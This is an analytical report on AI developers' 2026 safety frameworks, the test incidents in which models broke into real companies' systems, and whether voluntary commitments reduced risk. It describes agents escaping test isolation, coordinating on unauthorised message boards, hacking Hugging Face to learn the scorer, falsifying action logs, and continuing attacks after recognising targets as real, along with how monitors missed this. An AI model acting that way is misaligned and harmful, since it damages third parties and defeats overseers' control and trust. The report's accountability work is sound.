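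OpenAI's figures support the first part of this. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates are far below what a 27-hour time horizon would imply. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. But the rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% in March. Performance on real work seems to lag well behind test results while still improving quickly, and for a threshold based on pace, the improvement matters more than the level.

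### What Anthropic declared, and where

Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR read, described it as plausible that the speedup had exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, or about one doubling at METR's own rate.

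Anthropic made its decision public in the documents for its share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened once, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that this model probably does not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion concerns only that model. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

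The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to a Swedish summary by Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by recording all its critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans more security research and more thorough checks for misalignment.

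Acting on a forecast is a reasonable answer to the timing problem, because measurements of progress only cover research that has already happened. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a test. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

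A company usually has an incentive to conclude that its models are still below a threshold, so Anthropic's declaration that it had met this one counts in its favour. But meeting this threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to pause, and American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if that had meant losing a year of training and no outsider had been entitled to the truth.

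## What happened when models under test reached real systems in 2026

To learn how well a model can hack, a developer has to let it try, usually without the filters that block such requests from customers. The model therefore has the fewest restrictions at the stage when its developer knows least about it. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into real companies' computers during such tests.

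### Rules that start at release

Most rules in safety frameworks apply when a company wants to release a model, as with OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover models that only its staff use, but its policy leaves out cyberattacks.

The gap widens because developers usually choose a model's safeguards based on test results, so the riskiest tests happen before those safeguards are in place. Training and everyday use by staff raise the same problem, since a model with access to tools can do damage during either.

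The danger here is loss of control, and of the four companies, only Anthropic has a full threshold for it. The usual estimate of misuse risk misses this danger because it starts with the number of people who try to do harm. Nobody asked these models to attack a real company, so the estimated risk would have been zero however capable the models were.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may have no solution. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face. A research model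 that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

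The best figures on scale come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of these 1,200 joined the attack. Some others read the messages, recognised what was happening and refused to take part.

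The length of the attack depends on which event counts as its start. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's record starts on 9 July, with activity on an outside system, and lists about 17,600 actions by 13 July. The agents had first used a message board in May.

Accounts of the agents' motive also differ. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

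Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's network led to an investigation, which by the next day had connected OpenAI's agents to the attack. The agents' separate activity against OpenAI had set off the alert. Without that activity, OpenAI might have had to learn of their role from Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed their involvement on 21 July, about a week after the attack ended.

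### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July problems did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
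| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | None of the alerts OpenAI describes | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off its filters for the test, because they would have hidden what the models could do. But the test also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later found that its normal product setup could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also used AI monitors to read agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests.

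OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident, so this was an easy test for them. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June people had looked into an alert, found the message board and let the test continue.

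For that reason, the most useful change may be a new rule about the burden of proof. After a severe alert, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In June, the burden was on whoever wanted to stop.

OpenAI now also requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The company is isolating tests more strictly, clarifying who can stop a run, and training models to give up safely on impossible tasks. It has also restricted access to the research model's weights.

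There is strong independent evidence of what the agents did in the attack, but only weak independent evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

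OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents. All three involved tests from Irregular, which builds and runs hacking tests for developers. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about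 an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company but stopped when it identified the target as real.

At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it changed its mind, and it now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

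In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed the records, and it came across them while preparing material for METR, which is investigating all four incidents. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

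The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported Meta's case. Meta then confirmed it on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Osmonbekov that it would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026), but it does not appear to have done so yet.

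Google's incidents took the longest to become public. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google in late July. The public learned of the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal made inquiries, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google had informed the three companies and the federal authorities. It said it did not need to announce the incidents because the model did no damage and stopped each time it detected its mistake.

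| Developer | When the incident happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | The developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 20 July | 21 July | A failure of both alignment and security |
| Anthropic (first three) | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July | At first mainly operational, later misalignment |
| Anthropic (fourth) | January | August | September | Provisionally, no worse than the others |
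| Meta | Not stated | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | Similar to other companies' incidents |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | The model acted appropriately |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) lists OpenAI among the developers that Irregular told in late July. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own test environment. Irregular may have meant a different OpenAI incident.

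### Disclosure with and without pressure

Anthropic's is the clearest example of voluntary disclosure. The two victims it had been able to reach by the time of its first report had not noticed anything, so it could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. But OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection, and its announcement led directly to Anthropic's search.

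OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that came forward, published long reports and gave outsiders access to transcripts, whereas Meta and Google mostly issued short statements. The lack of detail matters because Google's explanation, that the model mistook the real websites for part of the test, is much like the one Anthropic first gave and then abandoned after weeks of study. Google also relies on Gemini having stopped. It may be right, but Anthropic's reruns show that a model can stop in one run and carry on in most others. Google has not said which version of Gemini was involved, so outsiders cannot do similar reruns.

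The three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws in their systems, so the incidents don't fit Google's comparison to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws. Google's better argument is that it told the people most directly affected. That protects the victims, but other developers also need to know when a test environment lets models reach real systems. Anthropic's January incident happened months before Google's. If Anthropic had noticed it then and warned others, Irregular might have fixed the problem before Gemini reached a real company.

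In August, a letter to Meta released by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. It said misconfigurations were unacceptable with so much at stake.

### What has changed in the rules

In July, no OpenAI model had officially reached the Critical level, so the framework's requirement for safeguards during development did not yet apply. OpenAI's new monitoring rule starts at a lower level of ability and would have covered the ExploitGym tests. But the company announced that rule in its response to the incident, and it is putting the new escalation rules into a separate incident response plan.

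Anthropic also made its main changes outside its framework. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its earlier security work had overlooked tests, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each test, make sure the task can be solved, and monitor the model as it works. Testers should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, whereas a model told that it has no access has reason to think that real websites are simulated.

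Google and Meta do not appear to have announced comparable changes to their frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework already covers some high-risk internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, but a model can break into other companies' systems well before it reaches that level of research ability.

These measures would have helped more than most of what the frameworks contained in July. They would be better in the frameworks, though, because a company can change an internal plan without telling anyone, and outsiders who have never seen the plan can't check whether staff followed it.

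### Staff who doubt the strongest models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies' strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that sources said controlling the systems had become difficult or even impossible in some tests.

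The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most staff at two large companies think. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist. But the sources have seen models that outsiders have not, and the summer's incidents make their account easier to believe.

Neither company dismissed the report. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Some employees were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop customers from misusing them, but the Hugging Face attack began during internal use. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

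### Ordinary security failures or a deeper problem

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes the more reassuring view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He argues that containment was the main issue and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Much of the evidence supports this. In the Irregular cases somebody had left a connection open, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly sealed. OpenAI had alerts and did not act on them. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was taken aback that the companies were not monitoring their models in real time.

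The incidents were also rare. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But developers run so many tests that rare events still happen. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about four bad ones. The search also covered runs without internet access, so the rate among runs with an open connection must be higher.

In the first week of July, OpenAI found the intrusion into its internal service, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests. A day later, agents were back on the internet by a different route. This is the best evidence for a deeper problem. Good security staff can fix the flaws they know about, but a model may find new ones faster than they can fix them.

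OpenAI measured a hundredfold drop in bad behaviour with its normal product setup, but that may also be less reassuring when agents can recruit one another. If 1,000 agents in a large test would otherwise go out of bounds, a hundredfold cut would still leave ten. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others had joined within hours. Of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% took part. Vaid's experiments with copied cheating support this concern.

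Monitoring also has weaknesses. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. At OpenAI, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked. The falsifications were small, and the agents meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but anyone relying on those records would also have been misled.

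The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that AI personal assistants that share email and documents could pass messages much as OpenAI's test agents did. He thinks this gives them what a computer worm needs to spread.

The security explanation accounts well for how most of the models got out, but much less well for what they did next. A sealed environment would have stopped Opus 4.7 from reaching a real company, but it would not have changed the model's willingness to attack one. Training seems to be reducing that willingness. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still high enough that a developer has to rely on containment.

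Most of the failures in 2026 were avoidable with methods the companies already had. OpenAI had not switched on its best monitoring, and Anthropic was relying on a single layer of defence, so the failures don't prove that developers cannot contain their models. But the evidence that the new defences work comes mostly from old transcripts and simulations, and they will have to contain models more capable than the ones that reached real systems.

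## Whether developers keep voluntary commitments, and whether that lowers risk

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised closer monitoring and better-sealed test environments. Developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and outsiders have checked how well they kept some of them. Most of these checks cover only whether a company did what it promised. But a company can keep a promise without lowering risk, either because it promised what it was already doing or because the change it made doesn't make anyone safer.

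A developer may promise to publish a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards. The promise has no effect if the developer would have published the card anyway. If the developer publishes it because of the promise but changes neither the model nor its safeguards, risk falls only if somebody reads the card and acts on it.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the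 rest with their two co-authors. A company got a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

The sixteen companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws.

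Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme against insider threats.

These scores can make a company look worse than it is. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security gets zero if it says nothing about it, and it may have good reason to stay silent, since describing defences can help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. Some of the eleven companies also build few models of their own, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models.

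The scores can also be too generous. Four of the 30 indicators cover marking or detecting AI-made images and audio. Companies that make neither could get all four points for doing nothing, which adds 13 percentage points to a score. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. They did not check whether companies' statements were true, so a company that described a security programme but never ran it would still get the point.

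OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models all got into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, were among the six highest scorers. They probably had more incidents because they have some of the most capable models and run many tests. A disclosure score is a poor guide to which company poses the most risk.

### Who published a framework

The main promise companies made at Seoul in 2024 was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on its devices. Of the sixteen companies that signed at the summit itself, ten had published a framework.

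Some of the ten were late or left things out. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the sixteen had not fully kept theirs, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. xAI published a draft that February that was largely placeholders, then a fuller version six months later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

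Publishing a framework is also a fairly low bar, given how poorly most of the twelve did when Stelling and colleagues scored them.

### Late and missing system cards

Developers also promised at the White House, and again at the Seoul summit, to report publicly on what their models can do and where they fall short. For several models released in 2025, the report was late, lacked detail or was missing.

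| Model | Released | Safety report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had tested the tool rigorously |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Short card 22 days later, test details in late April | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 2025 | Brief card | None reported |
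| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at release | None from the company; an adviser said it had run tests |

The Gemini case drew the most attention. Google's head of product for Gemini said the company released experimental models in a limited way to get feedback, and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full release. But TIME reports that Google had already made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute access to the model only after releasing it.

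In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Whether Google broke a promise depends on how one reads the promise. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the relevant passages from the White House and Seoul commitments and from a G7 code of conduct, and none of them gives a deadline. Google could therefore say that it eventually kept its word, but a report on whether a model is safe to release is most useful before the release. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, which would have supplied the missing deadline.

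OpenAI has a better defence for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best at the time, and OpenAI's own o3 outperformed GPT-4.1 on many tests. Leaving out the report was unhelpful, but it probably did not break the commitments.

xAI has the weakest case. It had promised transparency at Seoul, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, says that it did not answer questions about whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities but gave no results. If he is right, this was a failure to disclose rather than a failure to test, although outsiders could not tell whether the tests were any good. The company, now called SpaceXAI, did the same thing in 2026. It released Grok 4.5 in July with no system card, according to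 Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*, and Grok 4.6 followed in August without one, according to Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026).

### Disputes about what a framework requires

A company and its critics can disagree about what the company's published framework requires. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, describes three such disputes.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI answered that the requirement's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for.

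The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings a material improvement. Google said the existing tests applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had run further tests but not published them. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but Google has not confirmed this.

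The third dispute is the clearest because the rule set a numerical limit. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's explanation that the model was meant for programming and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That might have justified writing an exception into the framework beforehand, but xAI had not done so.

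It is much harder to show that a company has broken a vague commitment than a precise one. A count of broken commitments can therefore make companies with precise commitments look worse than those that committed to almost nothing.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than voluntary commitments. The July edition uses evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June and organised under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades. The table also shows whether each company signed the Seoul commitments and had published a framework.

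| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | yes | yes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | yes | no | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | yes | yes | D | F | 0.65 |
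| DeepSeek | no | no | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | yes | no | not graded | F | 0.33 |

No company scored above C+ in either edition, and three got failing grades in July. Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Part of the decline may come from changes to the Index, which now includes indicators for safety incidents and military use. This was also the first time xAI did not return the institute's survey. The evidence predates the Hugging Face attack, so the grades do not reflect it.

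The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, in some cases because rivals might not pause. It is unclear whether this broke the Seoul commitments, which let signatories change their approach if they publicly explain why. A company can also claim that it never broke a promise if it rewrites the promise before having to act on it.

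The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and this affects what it measures. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A careful company that disagreed with the institute could lose marks on both. Still, these are only two of 37 indicators, and the institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers can check the findings about pause commitments against the companies' own documents.

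### What the company would have done anyway

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without making a promise, so we cannot know whether the promise changed what it did. Comparing companies instead can be misleading. In Wang and colleagues' scores, the seven companies that signed the White House commitments first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged less than 45%. Two extra months of commitment are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

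Z.ai and Mistral, which signed at Seoul but never published a framework, average 0.6 on the Index, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, average 0.7. Signing alone therefore seems to have made little difference, although four companies in two countries are far too few to be sure. The five companies that published a framework average 1.8, but that is partly because the Index awards marks for frameworks.

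The timing of the frameworks is better evidence that the commitments influenced developers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, and nine more companies had one by the end of 2025. xAI's draft of February 2025 is especially strong evidence, because xAI had little apparent reason to publish it that month other than to meet a deadline. The draft was full of placeholders, so it did little for safety.

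Written rules also seem to affect decisions about particular models. Anthropic's use of its ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 is probably the best example. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on MASK, just under the company's limit of 50%. One score isn't enough to tell whether xAI worked on the model's honesty until it passed, which is the limit's purpose, or trained it to do well on that one test.

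A promise can also change conduct for the worse. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic's old policy could do this by putting pressure on the company to find its models safe. According to Gallagher, he does not think the company gave in to that pressure. A promise that nobody took seriously would not have created any pressure, so his account is evidence both that the pause commitment mattered and that it could have backfired.

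But companies sometimes hold back without having promised to. Anthropic, for example, delayed a major training run in autumn 2026, months after it had dropped that commitment.

### Whether risk fell

A commitment that changes what developers do may still not lower risk, and for the worst risks it is almost impossible to tell from outcomes whether it has. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1% and the commitments halved it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would rise from 97.0% to 98.5%, so three such years would be very weak evidence that the commitments had worked.

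In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies agreed to limit deceptive AI content in that year's elections, but their accord had no agreed measures of progress and no audits. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the companies reported about their efforts. Most answered questions from a US senator, but fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's website. On average, their reports covered about two-thirds of the commitments.

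The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also says there is no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of any major election. The companies' work may have helped, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. Without a way to separate these explanations, the outcome does not show whether the pledge worked.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a better test, because the US government has required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year since the late 1980s. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care to improve the industry's public image, which had suffered badly from the gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members had to accept codes of conduct on matters such as preventing pollution, but during the 1990s the programme required no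 outside certification and set no penalty for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with the rest of the industry. Michael Lenox told a student newspaper that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The whole industry was getting cleaner, which he attributed mostly to public pressure and greater efficiency, so the programme would have seemed to be working to anyone who looked only at its members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

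One objection is that the members may have differed from other companies before they joined. Companies with a bad reputation, for instance, had the most to gain from joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used factors that affected whether a company joined but should not have otherwise affected its plants' pollution. They too found that the programme made pollution worse.

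The same two economists found a more favourable result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran). A likely reason is that companies bear much more of the harm from accidents. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, voluntary commitments should work best against harms to the developer itself, such as theft of its model weights, and worst against harms that fall mainly on others.

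*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three weaknesses of self-regulation. Poor performers may join to improve their image (adverse selection). Members may make less effort after joining if outsiders cannot see what they do (moral hazard). Companies that do nothing still benefit when others improve the industry's reputation (free riding). All three could affect the Seoul commitments. Companies got good publicity as soon as they signed, and those that never published a framework are still listed as signatories.

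The chemical association later tightened its rules by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding outside audits. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo these audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The association says its members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. But its figures do not show how much non-members cut theirs over the same period, and King and Lenox's study shows why that comparison is necessary.

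### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies did more to check one another. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Every couple of years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. It shares the plants' grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so they can see which companies are falling short. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

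Nuclear plants became much more reliable over the next two decades. Unplanned emergency shutdowns, a sign that something has gone wrong, fell from several per reactor per year to less than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but its effect is even harder to isolate than that of Responsible Care. Every operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time.

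INPO was also backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that could close a plant. In 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president later called the plant an embarrassment to the industry.

### Whether AI developers meet the same conditions

The two programmes differed in many ways, so comparing them can't prove which conditions matter most. But INPO had nearly all the conditions that Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s, and AI developers' situation is closer to Responsible Care's.

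| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured outcome | Toxic releases from each plant | Unplanned shutdowns, among others | None agreed |
| Outside checks on conduct | Not required | Regular inspections | Some, mostly by invitation |
| A penalty for doing badly | None set | Insurance costs, pressure from other operators, and a regulator | Mostly bad publicity |
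| Everyone takes part | No | Yes | No |
| Members compete for customers | Yes | Mostly not, in the early decades | Yes |

AI developers have made the most progress on outside checks. Anthropic and OpenAI now let METR and others examine internal data that no outsider would have seen in 2024. But both companies chose their inspectors and could stop inviting them. A nuclear plant operator that turned INPO away would have had to answer to its insurer and the rest of its industry.

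The difference in competition may be the hardest to overcome. When INPO began, most American power companies had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by helping a plant in another state. They also knew that a second meltdown anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI developers also share some of the damage when one of them fails, as the public reaction to the incidents of 2026 showed. But a customer who leaves one developer usually goes to another, so a developer can also gain from a rival's failure.

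Developers could do more to measure risk without waiting for anyone else. Nuclear meltdowns are too rare to count, so the industry counts unplanned shutdowns instead. AI catastrophes are also too rare to count, and the closest equivalent to a shutdown might be a model getting out of its test environment or taking a seriously unauthorised action. Anthropic's search of its own test records in July produced a count of this kind. If every developer counted these events in the same way and published the rate each year, outsiders could begin to see whether the promises made after that summer had any effect.

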